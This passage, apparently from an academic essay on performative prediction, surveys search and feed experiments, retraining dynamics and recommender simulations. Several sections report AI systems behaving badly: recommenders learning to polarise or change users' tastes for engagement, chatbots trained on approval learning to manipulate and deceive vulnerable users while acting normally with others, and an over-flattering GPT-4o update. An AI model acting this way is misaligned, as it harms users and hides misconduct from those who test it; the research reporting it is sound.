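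In a newer experiment with a bigger change to the page, Agarwal and Sen (2026) randomly hid Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above the search results, from some users of a browser extension. The trade site PPC Land reports that the final sample was 1,065 people in the United States, and that the 770 who either saw the ordinary page or had the summaries hidden made 68,089 searches. Google would have shown a summary in about 41% of searches, and in those, hiding it raised clicks on unpaid links to other sites from 0.37 to 0.62 per search. In ProMarket, Agarwal and Sen write that showing a summary reduced these clicks by 39.8% and did not change clicks on sponsored links or how often people searched.

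Agarwal and Sen don't frame their result as performative power, but it gives a lower bound on that power in the same way. Showing a summary changes the number of clicks by at least 0.25 per search where one appears, or about 0.10 averaged over all searches. Some of the lost clicks may be ones users no longer needed because the summary had answered their question. Hardt and colleagues treat performative power as a sign of "potential for harm to users", and say that showing actual harm takes further argument.

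The experiments give lower limits on P, so we can't use their numbers in the bound on steering gains. We would need an upper limit to show that a firm could gain only a little. The experiments show that a search engine can move a large share of clicks, but not whether it could earn more by doing so than by ranking well.

Setting an upper limit on the gain requires a theory of how people respond. *Platform-Induced Coordination* (2026) offers one for a platform that decides which users see which others, when users care about what the others are doing. Showing people more of the users most inclined to take part in some collective action raises participation, and showing more of those least inclined lowers it. The extremes of these two arrangements give the highest and lowest participation the platform can reach. The calculation from display position assumes that users don't affect one another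 in this way.

### Moving a click is not changing a taste

A user with fixed tastes may click the top result because it saves effort or because they trust the search engine's ordering. If the engine moves another result to the top, the same user may click that one instead. The power measured here could therefore be large even if no deployment changed what anyone likes.

The Powermeter experiment could not have detected such a change, because its analysis assumes that rearranging one search has no effect on later ones. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues kept the rearrangements small partly to make this assumption plausible. A similar experiment on Bing in the Commission's investigation had to stop after a week because users reacted to the poorer results. Agarwal and Sen's main preregistered outcomes in *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* also measure immediate behaviour: clicks, scrolling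 and time on the page.

In the clickbait example, whether a policy gains by converting users depends on the chance that one attempt changes a user's taste. Click rates don't measure that chance, because an item that gets twice the clicks at the top of the page might change the tastes of half the extra viewers or of none. Measuring it requires longer experiments that also ask people about their attitudes, such as *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), which reordered social media feeds for months.

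### Users who steer in return

A platform that learns from its users' data also gives them a way to influence it. *Look-Ahead Reasoning on Learning Platforms* (Zhu, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner, 2025) compares users who each act in their own interest with users who coordinate. Selfish users may predict how everyone else's behaviour will change the next model and adapt in advance. Under the conditions that make repeated retraining converge, this foresight gets the platform to a stable model faster, but it is the same model the platform would have reached without it, so the users end up no better off.

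The reason is that one person's data hardly affects the model. Suppose a service forecasts how long fans of a minor genre will watch it and gives the genre more prominence when the forecast is higher. Each extra minute in the forecast raises a fan's utility by 1, and watching d minutes more than they would like lowers it by d²/4. A fan acting alone cannot move the forecast, so their best choice is d = 0. If all the fans agree to watch 2 extra minutes, the forecast rises by 2 and each fan's utility rises by 2 − 1 = 1.

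The agreement is fragile because fans who stay out can gain more than those who join. If only half the fans join, the members do best by adding 1 extra minute each. The forecast then rises by half a minute, so members gain 0.25 while the fans who did nothing gain 0.5.

Zhu and colleagues prove a bound on the benefit of coordination that depends on how the users' aims relate to the platform's. Coordination has no benefit if users want exactly what the platform wants, or exactly the opposite. Retraining has brought the model to a point where small adjustments don't change its average loss, so they don't help users whose utility is just a positive or negative multiple of that loss. In the example, the service wants an accurate forecast and the fans want a high one, and both can get what they want by changing the outcome being forecast.

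*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a more realistic case, in which users alter their music playlists to influence a recommender's suggestions. One altered playlist has little effect, but enough of them together can steer the recommendations. Recommendations for other users stay largely the same.

Several groups may try this at once. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analyses groups that each teach a classifier to link some altered feature with an outcome they want. The groups' success depends on their sizes and on how well their goals align. A follow-up, *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026), derives bounds on what each group can achieve. A group can calculate its own bounds with only partial knowledge of the others' sizes and strategies.

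## Which training methods find the gain, and what experiments show

A training method may never find the model that would change users to the firm's benefit, even when such a model exists. In the loan example, repeated retraining led the bank away from the exaggerated forecasts that scored best. In the clickbait example, retraining eliminated the small amount of clickbait the service started with. Both the bank and the service retrained on records of people who had met only the current model, and such records don't show how people would respond to a different one.

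### Two terms in the gradient

Training usually proceeds in small steps. At each step the method works out the slope of the average loss with respect to every parameter, then moves the parameters downhill. The list of slopes is the gradient. For performative risk each slope has two terms, because θ determines both the predictions and the population. With a single parameter,

PR′(θ) = E[ℓ′(z; θ)] + E[ℓ(z; θ) × s(z)]

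where both averages are over records z drawn from D(θ). In the first term, ℓ′(z; θ) is the rate at which the loss on a record changes with θ if the record itself stays the same. In the second, s(z) is the proportional rate at which record z becomes more common as θ rises (the derivative of the logarithm of its probability). This second term is negative when raising θ replaces records that have a high loss with records that have a low one.

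In the loan example, with μ = ε = 0.2, the first term is −0.4 + 1.6θ and the second is −0.4θ. At the stable model, θ = 0.25, the first term is zero but the second is −0.1, so raising θ would still lower the risk. The −0.1 comes from changes in the applicants. In the better group, a repaid loan has a squared loss of 0.0625 and a default has one of 0.5625, a difference of 0.5. Raising θ by 0.01 turns 0.2% of the group from defaulters into repayers, which lowers the group's average loss by 0.002 × 0.5 = 0.001, or 0.1 per unit of θ. At the optimal model, θ = 0.333, the two terms cancel at 0.133 and −0.133.

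Repeated retraining follows only the first term. If the bank starts with θ = 0 and fits each new model to the latest records, it gets 0.2, then 0.24, then 0.248, and the distance to the stable model shrinks to a fifth each time. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges in this way under two main conditions. The loss must curve upwards strongly enough in the parameters, and the population must not be too sensitive to them. Retraining may well change people along the way, but it doesn't count any gain from changing them when it chooses the parameters.

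Where those conditions fail, ignoring the second term can lead to much worse results. *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Ying and Zou, 2021) gives an example in which the loss is zθ, θ lies between −1 and 1, and the average of z rises with θ. Suppose that θ is the quantity a trader buys (negative if the trader sells) and z is the price, which averages 0.4 + θ. The trader does best by selling 0.2 units at a price of 0.2, which earns 0.04. A trader who takes small steps, treating each price as given, ends up selling 0.4 units, where the price is zero and the trader earns nothing. Full retraining is worse. At any positive price the trader sells a whole unit, which pushes the price down to −0.6. The trader then buys a whole unit, and the price rises to 1.4. This cycle repeats forever, and the trader loses money every time.

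### Estimating how people respond

To follow the second term, a firm needs to know how the data would change if the model changed. It knows its loss function but not D(θ), so it has to deploy models to learn how people respond.

The simplest way to find the gain is to deploy two slightly different models and compare their scores afterwards. If the bank tried θ = 0.25 and θ = 0.26, its risk would fall from 0.1875 to 0.1866, a difference that includes the effect of the change in applicants. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call methods of this kind derivative-free, because they use only measured scores to find which change to the model lowers the risk. An A/B test, in which a company randomly assigns users to one of two versions and keeps the one with the better results, uses the same information. Nobody at the company has to intend to change users or understand why one version did better.

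The policy an A/B test can select depends on how long the test runs. In the clickbait service example, each discerning user has a 0.5 chance of converting whenever they see clickbait. After three visits per user, the group shown only clickbait has brought in 1.65 on average and the group shown only quality has brought in 1.8, so the company would keep the quality feed. After four visits the totals are 2.475 and 2.4, so the company would switch to clickbait. The comparison also assumes that the two groups don't influence each other. If converted users passed clickbait on to friends in the quality group, the test would understate the difference.

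Comparing slightly different policies works well only if the risk curve has no local minimum other than the global one. The clickbait example does have such a minimum. Adding a little clickbait lowers the service's reward, although a feed of nothing but clickbait would earn the most. To find that feed, the service would have to try a policy very different from its current one.

*Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback* (2022) adapts bandit algorithms, which balance trying new options against using the best one so far, to this wider search. After each deployment, the firm sees the whole population, not just a single score, and the method uses this to calculate how every other model would do on those people. The only unknown is how much the people would change in response to another model, and a limit on their sensitivity bounds that change.

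For instance, suppose the bank has deployed θ = 0.25 and knows that repayment rates change by at most 0.2 for each unit of θ. On the present applicants, another model θ′ has a loss of 0.1875 + (θ′ − 0.25)². The change in the applicants can lower this loss by at most 0.2 × |θ′ − 0.25|, because a changed outcome alters the loss by at most 1. Any model more than 0.2 away from 0.25 must therefore be worse than the one in use, so after a single deployment the bank can limit its trials to models between 0.05 and 0.45. The algorithm repeats this elimination after each deployment and converges to the set of performative optima.

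Izzo and colleagues estimate the second term with an explicit model of the response. Their method, performative gradient descent, assumes that the analyst knows the general form of the population, such as a bell curve with an unknown mean, and only has to learn how the mean varies with θ. The analyst starts with ordinary gradient steps and records the results. The bank, for example, might deploy θ = 0.20 and then θ = 0.24 during routine retraining, and see repayment in the better group rise from 74% to 74.8%. Dividing 0.008 by 0.04 gives the feedback strength, ε = 0.2, which the bank can use to compute the second term and so learn how to steer its applicants.

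The method needs at least as many past deployments as the model has parameters. This makes it infeasible for a recommender with millions of parameters, but a firm could apply the idea to a few settings, such as the share of clickbait.

### Algorithms for performatively optimal policies

Until 2025, researchers in performative reinforcement learning worked only on stable policies. That year, Chen and Huang introduced an algorithm that converges to an optimal policy. It estimates the gradient by testing policies slightly to either side of the current one, each in the environment it produces. Chen and Huang also add a bonus for randomness, weighted by λ, to the reward. If λ is large enough relative to the environment's sensitivity to the policy, any policy with zero gradient is optimal.

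The bonus changes which policy is best, though. In the clickbait example, adding λ times the entropy of the choice between quality and clickbait to the reward removes the dip in the reward curve once λ reaches about 0.23. (Entropy measures randomness and here equals −θ ln θ − (1 − θ) ln(1 − θ), where θ is the probability of clickbait.) With λ = 0.5, a service that tested small changes could move steadily from almost no clickbait to the new optimum, which shows clickbait about 90% of the time and earns 0.78 per visit before the bonus. So a bonus that engineers add to encourage exploration would lead this service to a gain it would otherwise have missed.

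Basu, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Policy Gradient*, derive the gradient of performative value directly:

∇V(π, M(π)) = E Σ γ^k [A_k × (∇ log π + ∇ log P_π) + ∇r_π]

Here A_k, the advantage, measures how much better the action at step k is than the policy's average action. The term with ∇ log π is the gradient that ordinary reinforcement learning follows. The other two terms account for the policy's effect on the transition probabilities and the rewards.

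Researchers compared the new algorithm with two methods that look for stable policies, using a gridworld, a toy problem in which an agent moves between squares. One of the two methods retrains on only the latest data, and the other mixes in data from earlier deployments. Over 1,000 iterations and 20 runs, the new algorithm's average return rose from about 0 to about 18, or to 11 with an entropy bonus. The method that used only the latest data settled almost at once and stayed near 0. The method that mixed in older data did not improve noticeably either.

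The theoretical guarantee is much weaker than this result. Basu and colleagues first consider environments in which rewards are linear in the policy's parameters and transition probabilities follow a particular exponential formula. They prove that, in these environments, the algorithm gets within roughly 1/(1 − γ) of the optimal value if rewards lie between −1 and 1. At γ = 0.9, that allows a shortfall of about 10, and even the worst possible policy can fall short by at most 20. For smoothly responding environments in general, the allowed gap is larger and grows with 1/(1 − γ)². Basu and colleagues also describe gridworld as the only benchmark available for such algorithms, so the experiment provides little evidence about recommenders.

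Stability remains easier to reach than optimality. In *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal (2026) shows that a learner that randomises among several policies can reach local stability however abruptly the environment responds. The mix of policies is locally stable if no small adjustment would improve it, judging by the states that the deployed policies visit. Mandal points out that finding an optimal policy still requires regularity conditions like those that the two 2025 algorithms rely on.

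### When tastes are part of the state

A recommender needs none of these special algorithms if its designers treat the user's taste as part of the state, because the environment's rules then don't depend on the policy. The terms ∇ log P_π and ∇r_π are zero, so the ordinary gradient is complete. Standard reinforcement learning therefore finds the gain from changing tastes, just as a chess program learns to give up a pawn for a better position.

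Q-learning is a standard method that estimates the long-run value of each action in each state. At a discount factor of 0.9, showing a discerning user clickbait now has a long-run value of 7.91, compared with 7.72 for showing quality, assuming optimal actions afterwards in both cases. The learner therefore chooses clickbait once its estimates are accurate.

The service doesn't have to measure tastes for this to work. Carroll and colleagues model recommenders whose choices depend on everything the user has seen and clicked so far, and this history can substitute for the user's taste if it predicts how they will respond. The learner does need data on what happens after a conversion, from live users, old records or a simulator. Records that contain only quality items provide no evidence that clickbait could ever be worthwhile.

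### Pleasing, selecting and changing users

When the average reward rises after training, the model may be pleasing users better, keeping the ones who are easily pleased, or making users easier to please. These are easy to confuse, as the clickbait example shows. If 80 of 100 users are discerning, 20 are easily pleased, and all of them see clickbait, the average reward is 0.42.

A better model could recognise each user's taste and show quality content to discerning users and clickbait to the rest. The average would rise to 0.66 without any user changing. Or the clickbait might drive away 50 of the discerning users, which would make the average 0.54 among those who remain, still without changing anyone's taste. The average would also be 0.54 if everybody stayed but the clickbait converted 20 of the discerning users.

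The total reward does differ between the last two cases. It starts at 42, falls to 27 if the 50 users leave, and rises to 54 if the 20 convert. In this example, a service that trained its model on total reward would lose by driving people away, whereas one that trained on average reward or prediction accuracy would gain.

### Tests of which methods respond to the incentive

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, by David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike, examines whether a learner that is supposed to ignore its influence on later data actually does. Its first two tests are small and involve no users.

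In one experiment, the learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction is zero for each. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one number, the other becomes perfectly predictable on the next round, so it can accept a larger error now for a smaller one later. Ordinary gradient descent almost never led it to make this trade. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many copies of a model in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the surviving models often predicted more than 0.5, even though the loss function was the same.

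The other test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting always earns ½ more in the current round, but cooperating raises the next round's reward by 1. An agent with a discount factor of zero counts only the current round's reward, so it should defect. Such agents did defect under ordinary training, but many cooperated under population-based training.

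Even with a discount factor of zero and no second layer of selection, Q-learning also failed in three of five runs, cooperating about 80–90% of the time. An agent that usually repeats its last move cooperates mostly in rounds that follow cooperation, when rewards are high anyway, so it credits the current move with a reward that came from the previous one. Designers who rely on a short horizon to prevent steering would therefore have to check that the learner behaves as if its horizon were short.

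Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news service. In the simulation, showing a user an article always raises that type of user's interest in the topic, and how often users come back depends on how much they like the top article. A small neural network learned to predict what each user would click, and success was measured by its accuracy. They ran the simulation 20 times with population-based training, using 20 learners, and 20 times without it.

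Population-based training made the predictions accurate sooner. It also made users' interests change faster and further, and the mix of users change faster. After a few hundred steps, the audience had typically narrowed to a single type of user. When learners of equal accuracy were compared, population-based training increased these shifts only for learners that were more than 60% accurate, and reduced them for weaker learners. It seems that only fairly good learners could take advantage of their influence on users.

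The simulation measures selection and taste change separately, and both appear. The programmers wrote both effects into the users, so the comparison between training methods is the informative result. Moving the learners between separate copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from its own past influence, largely solved the problem in the two small tests but did not work in the news simulation.

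### Simulated recommenders with a long horizon

Evans and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, study a learner with a long horizon. They use the term "user tampering" for a recommender's attempts to raise its later reward by changing the user. In their simulation of a media service, a Q-learning recommender consistently learned to polarise users with its early recommendations, then earned steadier clicks by catering to their polarised views. This policy clearly makes users easier to please, though the researchers had again programmed the users to be polarisable.

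Carroll and colleagues ran a more detailed comparison in their work on penalising preference shifts. They represented each user's taste as a direction on a circle, starting near 130°. Users chose from a list of items in proportion to how much they liked them, with some randomness. They chose more consistently if their tastes were near 80° or especially 270°, which let a recommender achieve higher engagement. Tastes also drifted towards whatever would be convenient given what users had come to expect from the service.

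They trained one recommender to maximise engagement at the next step and another to maximise it over the long run. Each also had a version with a penalty for taste shifts, which added two scores to engagement. One rated the chosen items by the user's initial tastes. The other used the tastes that the user would have developed while seeing random recommendations. The table gives average totals for 1,000 simulated users:

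| Recommender | Engagement | By initial tastes | By tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short horizon, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The unpenalised long-horizon recommender got 31% more engagement than the short-horizon one, and its users ended up concentrated in one region of the circle. Judged by their initial tastes, what they now chose was worth nothing to them. No simulated user could leave, so selection can't explain the result. The recommender had made its users easier to please. The short-horizon recommender moved users less far in the same direction, even though it had no incentive to do so.

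The penalty raised the long-horizon recommender's score under users' initial tastes from −0.08 to 6.21, but engagement fell by 30%, to below that of the unpenalised short-horizon recommender. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, though a company that depends on engagement might disagree. For the short-horizon recommender, the penalty raised engagement as well as the other two scores. Evidently, a method that looks only one step ahead can miss engagement that it would find with a slightly different objective.

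A real company can't look up its users' tastes, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a neural network to infer them from simulated viewing records. They then trained recommenders against the network instead of the simulated users. The penalty still helped, raising the sum of the three scores from 3.36 to 15.52. But the network overestimated the unpenalised recommender's sum, putting it at 7.17. An audit that relied on such a network would have ranked the two recommenders correctly but understated how badly the unpenalised one did.

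Carroll and colleagues say they set up the simulation so that a long-horizon recommender would act on its incentive, and that real settings may differ. The results show that ordinary training finds the gain when it exists, but not how often it exists.

### Chatbots trained on approval

A chatbot can also earn a better score by changing what it says to the people who are easiest to please. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained language models to get positive ratings from simulated users. Some of these users would reward harmful behaviour, such as encouraging a bad habit, and the models learned to manipulate and deceive them. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to recognise them and behaved normally with everybody else.

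This is a kind of selection in which nobody leaves, but the model treats users who are already easily pleased differently. These users were vulnerable from the start of the simulation, so the experiment doesn't show a model making people more vulnerable. It does show that average behaviour can be a poor guide, since a test on typical users would have found little wrong. Williams and colleagues also found that further safety training, or filtering the training data with another language model, sometimes helped but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

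More recent experiments have used real people. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2025) reports two preregistered experiments with 1,604 participants. In one, people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who talked to a flattering version became more convinced they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

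Flattery thus pleased people and changed them in the same conversation. It isn't obvious that the change in their view of the conflict makes them easier to please next time. Greater trust might, if people who trust a chatbot go on to approve of worse answers from it. To test that, researchers would have to give both groups the same later answers and compare the ratings. Researchers also chose which participants got the flattering version, so the experiment measures how flattery affects people but doesn't show whether training would lead a chatbot to flatter them.

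An episode at OpenAI suggests that training and testing can favour flattery. In April 2025 the company withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because the model had become excessively agreeable. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the signals that had kept flattery in check. Small A/B tests had looked favourable, though some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The episode is evidence that optimising for approval led a deployed model to please users in a way OpenAI then rejected. It isn't evidence that users' standards changed, since a model can flatter people without changing them.

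### What is known about real platforms

Several parts of the argument hold for real services. Companies train recommenders for long-run engagement. Carroll and colleagues cite work at YouTube and Meta, among others, and say it has significantly improved performance. Recommendations also strongly affect what people watch and click, as the Netflix estimates and the search experiments showed. But Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the extent of manipulative influence on preferences in practice "has yet to be measured".

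Sceptics can point to the largest experiment on the question. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues moved a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the usual ranked feed to a chronological one for three months around the 2020 US election. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw noticeably different posts, but their political attitudes and polarisation did not change significantly. If three months of a different feed can't shift people's views, a recommender may be unable to gain much by shifting them.

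That experiment removed the algorithm for people who had used it for years, so it tested whether the algorithm's effects wear off. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested both adding and removing a ranked feed on X over seven weeks in 2023. Switching users from a chronological feed to the ranked one increased their engagement and moved some of their political opinions in a conservative direction. Switching users the other way had no comparable effect. This seems to be partly because the ranked feed led people to follow new accounts, mostly of conservative activists, and they kept following them after the ranking was switched off.

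A deployed algorithm has changed people's opinions while engagement rose, but this doesn't yet show that the platform gained by making its users easier to please. The ranked feed may have raised engagement simply by matching posts to existing interests, and changed opinions as a by-product. Opinions on policy also aren't the same as tastes in content. The lasting effect on whom people followed is more relevant, but following different accounts changes what the service shows them as well as, perhaps, what they like. Luo and colleagues faced the same problem in explaining why late-night viewing stayed high after the bedtime campaign.

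The sceptics' claim that nobody has shown a platform changing tastes for this purpose therefore stands, but that doesn't mean platforms don't do it. A months-long A/B test could favour a version that changes users' tastes even if nobody at the company was looking for such a change, and the engagement figures used to pick the winner wouldn't show why it won.

A platform could find out by randomly assigning new users to a long-horizon or a short-horizon recommender for several months, then showing both groups the same feed. In the clickbait example, a feed with equal parts quality and clickbait would bring in 0.45 per visit from a discerning user and 0.55 from an easily pleased one, so any remaining gap between the groups would come from the users. The researchers would also have to track who left, because a group that had lost its discerning members would look the same as one whose discerning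 members had become easily pleased. To learn whether the gain from changing tastes had influenced the training, they could retrain the recommender in a simulator where tastes stay fixed and see whether it still made the same recommendations.

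## Is performative optimality simply good decision-making?

Suppose a company ran such an experiment and found that its recommender had gained by changing people's tastes. The company could reply that every recommender affects its users, and that a responsible designer ought to choose the best of those effects. This argument has four premises:

1. Deploying a model is an act, and the changes it causes in people are among the consequences of that act.
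2. We should judge acts by their consequences.
3. A system still affects people even if its designers ignore those effects.
4. The loss or reward measures the consequences that matter.

If all four are true, designers should choose the performatively optimal model or policy, because it has the best score once we count the effects of deploying it.

Researchers often take this conclusion for granted. Perdomo and colleagues introduced performative risk as a natural objective for models that influence their own data. Chen and Huang likewise treat stable policies as second best to optimal ones.

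Some people deny that only consequences count. They may think, for example, that a doctor shouldn't mislead patients even when it helps them recover. Even if they are wrong, the argument has a weakness in its claim that the loss or reward measures what matters.

### What goes wrong without foresight

A model trained without accounting for feedback can still change the outcomes it predicts. In the loan example, supervised learning moved repayment rates away from 70% and 30%, although nobody had chosen the model for that purpose. When feedback is negative, a naive forecast can shift people more than the optimal one does.

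Ignoring feedback can also be very costly. For example, suppose a bus company runs θ buses an hour, up to a maximum of 10. Each bus carries z paying passengers, and running the service costs θ²/2, so the company's profit is θz − θ²/2. People use buses more when the buses come often, and in the long run z = 0.8θ.

With 10 buses an hour, each carries 8 passengers and the profit is 80 − 50 = 30. Going by its records, the company assumes that each bus would keep its 8 passengers if the service changed, in which case the most profitable service would be 8 buses, with a profit of 32. So it cuts the service to 8, but passengers leave until each bus carries 6.4, and the profit falls to 19.2. The company repeats the calculation with the new records and gets 6.4 buses (an average over the day, say). Every round of retraining cuts the service by another fifth, and the company ends up with no buses and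 no profit.

Running no buses is the only performatively stable choice and also the least profitable. The optimum is to run all 10, which is better for the passengers too.

Apart from the buses, this is a construction that Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic use in *Outside the Echo Chamber*. Their loss is −βθz + (γ/2)θ², where β and γ are positive constants, and the data respond according to z = εθ. Substituting for z gives

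PR(θ) = (γ/2 − εβ)θ²

Each round of retraining multiplies θ by εβ/γ, so retraining converges to θ = 0 if ε is below γ/β. But θ = 0 has the highest performative risk of any model if ε is above γ/(2β). Retraining therefore converges to the worst model when ε is between these two values, as it is for the bus company, where β = γ = 1 and ε = 0.8. The gap in performative risk between the stable and optimal models grows with the square of the largest θ allowed, so it can be arbitrarily large.

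Perdomo and colleagues proved that stable and optimal models are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L is the most that the loss can change when the data change by one unit. This is reassuring only if L is small. For the buses L is 10, so the limit is 16, which rules nothing out because the service can't run more than 10 buses.

Foresight can help patients as well as companies. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) discusses models that forecast whether a patient will return to hospital soon after discharge. A high forecast may lead staff to arrange follow-up care, which can prevent the return. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 40% of a group would return without follow-up and 10% with it, and that staff follow up everyone whose forecast is above 30%. Any forecast above 30% then leads to a 10% return rate, and any other forecast leads to a 40% rate, so no fixed forecast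 for the group can be calibrated.

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* proves that a forecaster can nevertheless pass any finite list of calibration tests, provided the tests treat nearly equal forecasts alike. The method trains a model on a sequence of cases while people respond to its forecasts, then uses a randomly chosen earlier version of the model for each new case. In the hospital, it could forecast 30% for two thirds of the patients and 31% for the rest. The first group gets no follow-up and 40% return, while the second group gets follow-up and 10% return. Overall 30% return, so the forecasts pass any test too coarse to tell 30% from 31%.

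The performatively optimal model forecasts 31% for everybody. That forecast is false, but every patient gets follow-up and only 10% return. The model's expected squared loss is 0.13, compared with 0.21 for the random mixture. Calibration here would leave most patients without the follow-up that the optimum gives them.

The placebo example from Tsoy and colleagues also supports the view. An exaggerated forecast of 85% recovery raised the actual rate from 70% to 74.5%, or 45 more recoveries per thousand patients. But the exaggeration does harm if the patients could have taken a better drug. A rival drug with a 76% recovery rate and an accurate forecast would look much worse, and anyone who chose by the forecasts would pick the less effective drug and lower the chance of recovery by 1.5 percentage points.

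### When the most predictable outcome is a bad one

In these three examples, the change that improves the score also happens to help people, but a change can easily improve the score without helping them. Suppose Y = 1 in the coin example means that a student leaves school early. Students with X = +1 are at high risk and those with X = −1 are at low risk. The feedback is positive, perhaps because teachers expect less of students with high scores. The rates are far higher than in most real schools, but keeping the same numbers lets us reuse the earlier results.

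With the supervised model, 74% of the high-risk group and 26% of the low-risk group leave. With the performatively optimal model, the rates are 76.7% and 23.3%. If the groups are equal in size, half the students leave under either model. The optimal model only widens the gap between the groups, from 48 percentage points to 53.3.

This change reduces squared loss because the loss is lower when the outcome is more certain, whichever outcome that is. A group in which 76.7% leave is as predictable as one in which 76.7% stay, so the loss falls by the same amount when high-risk students become more likely to leave as when low-risk students become more likely to stay.

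The placebo example has the same defect. If the disease were harder to treat, so that only 30% of patients would otherwise recover, the optimal forecast would be 15%. That forecast would discourage patients, and only 25.5% would recover. The result would be 45 fewer recoveries per thousand patients, whereas the same rule produced 45 more with the better drug.

In Fybish and Susnjak's other medical example, a high forecast of death can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment and give supportive care instead, and the patient may die as a result. Suppose that 60% of a group of patients would die with treatment and 95% without it, and that doctors withdraw treatment when the forecast risk of death is above 80%. Forecasts of 60% and 95% would both come true, so both are calibrated and stable, and checking the records after deployment would reveal no fault in either. But the expected squared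 loss is 0.24 for the 60% forecast and 0.0475 for the 95% forecast. The performatively optimal model therefore forecasts 95%, and 35 more patients in every hundred die than if it forecast 60%.

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) is about harm of this kind. In the example above, someone who ignored feedback would have done better. They would have forecast 60% using records from before the model existed, when doctors treated everybody, and treatment would have continued. Premises 1 to 3 still hold. Withdrawing treatment has terrible consequences, and the designers are responsible for them, but squared loss doesn't measure them.

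### Scoring only the outcome

A defender of performative optimality could reply that the school and the hospital chose the wrong loss. The definition allows any loss, so the school could minimise the number of students who leave. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2022) describes this kind of objective, where the loss depends only on the outcome, not the forecast.

To minimise dropout, the school must be able to forecast each group separately, because the coin's single parameter always moves the groups in opposite directions and the average stays at 50%. If the school announces a dropout forecast of p, 0.6 + 0.2p of the high-risk group leave and 0.2 + 0.2p of the low-risk group. Forecasting zero for everyone therefore minimises dropout, lowering the rates to 60% and 20%. The average falls from 50% to 40%, which is a larger drop than any accurate forecast could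 achieve.

But the forecast is false and useless to anyone who wants to know which students need help. If the feedback were negative, because teachers offered help to students with high scores, the best forecast would be 100% for everybody, which would be equally uninformative. And if there were only a few tutoring places, raising everyone's score wouldn't create more.

People may also stop believing such forecasts. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports a warning by Cowgill and Stevenson that building social preferences into predictions can backfire, because the people who make the final decisions may ignore predictions that conflict with their own preferences. *Formalizing questions about feedback loops from model predictions*, a blog post signed Jessica, notes that even a more accurate model can lead to worse decisions if its forecasts differ so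 much from what people expect that they stop trusting it. A complete distribution map would include this loss of trust, but a short trial might end before teachers noticed that every forecast was zero.

The school could instead count both accuracy and dropout, by adding half the dropout rate to the squared loss. The table compares this with the other options:

| How the school forecasts | High-risk: forecast, then dropout | Low-risk: forecast, then dropout | Average dropout | Squared loss |
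|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning | 70%, 74% | 30%, 26% | 50% | 0.194 |
| Calibrated | 75%, 75% | 25%, 25% | 50% | 0.188 |
| Least squared loss | 83.3%, 76.7% | 16.7%, 23.3% | 50% | 0.183 |
| Squared loss plus half of dropout | 75%, 75% | 8.3%, 21.7% | 48.3% | 0.188 |
| Least dropout | 0%, 60% | 0%, 20% | 40% | 0.400 |

The combined objective improves on squared loss alone, but compared with calibrated forecasts it helps only the low-risk students. The incentives to exaggerate and to reassure happen to cancel out for the high-risk students, but both push the forecast down for the low-risk students, making it too low.

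Fybish and Susnjak report that the philosopher Khosrowi criticizes both of the usual attitudes to this problem. Forecasters who treat a forecast's influence as potentially good may let values shape the model in ways that damage its credibility, while those who try to counteract that influence may give up real benefits. The school faces this choice as long as it uses one number both to inform people and to affect them.

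### Keeping the forecast separate from the decision

Kim and Perdomo propose a way to separate these tasks. Their model predicts the outcome for each person under each possible decision. A decision-maker then chooses an objective and uses the predictions to find the decision that serves it best.

Suppose the school can offer a student tutoring or not, and that the students respond to the tutoring and not to any published score. The model might predict these dropout rates:

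| | No tutoring | Tutoring |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk student | 70% | 50% |
| Low-risk student | 30% | 25% |

All four predictions can be true together, like the two Covid forecasts earlier. A school that wanted the fewest dropouts would tutor every student, and on average 37.5% would drop out. If the school considered tutoring a student a tenth as bad as a dropout, it would tutor only the high-risk students, and 40% would drop out.

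A school that wanted its forecasts to be as accurate as possible would instead tutor only the students who need it less. Tutoring a high-risk student brings the risk of dropout to 50%, where the outcome is hardest to predict, while tutoring a low-risk student makes the outcome more predictable. With separate predictions, administrators can see what this objective would lead to before they adopt it.

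Kim and Perdomo call a model of this kind a performative omnipredictor. For every objective on a given list, the decisions it recommends must do about as well as the best rule in some comparison class. The model can meet this standard without predicting every outcome correctly, which may be impossible. Kim and Perdomo prove that such a model always exists. Its size depends on how complicated the objectives and rules are, not on how complicated people are.

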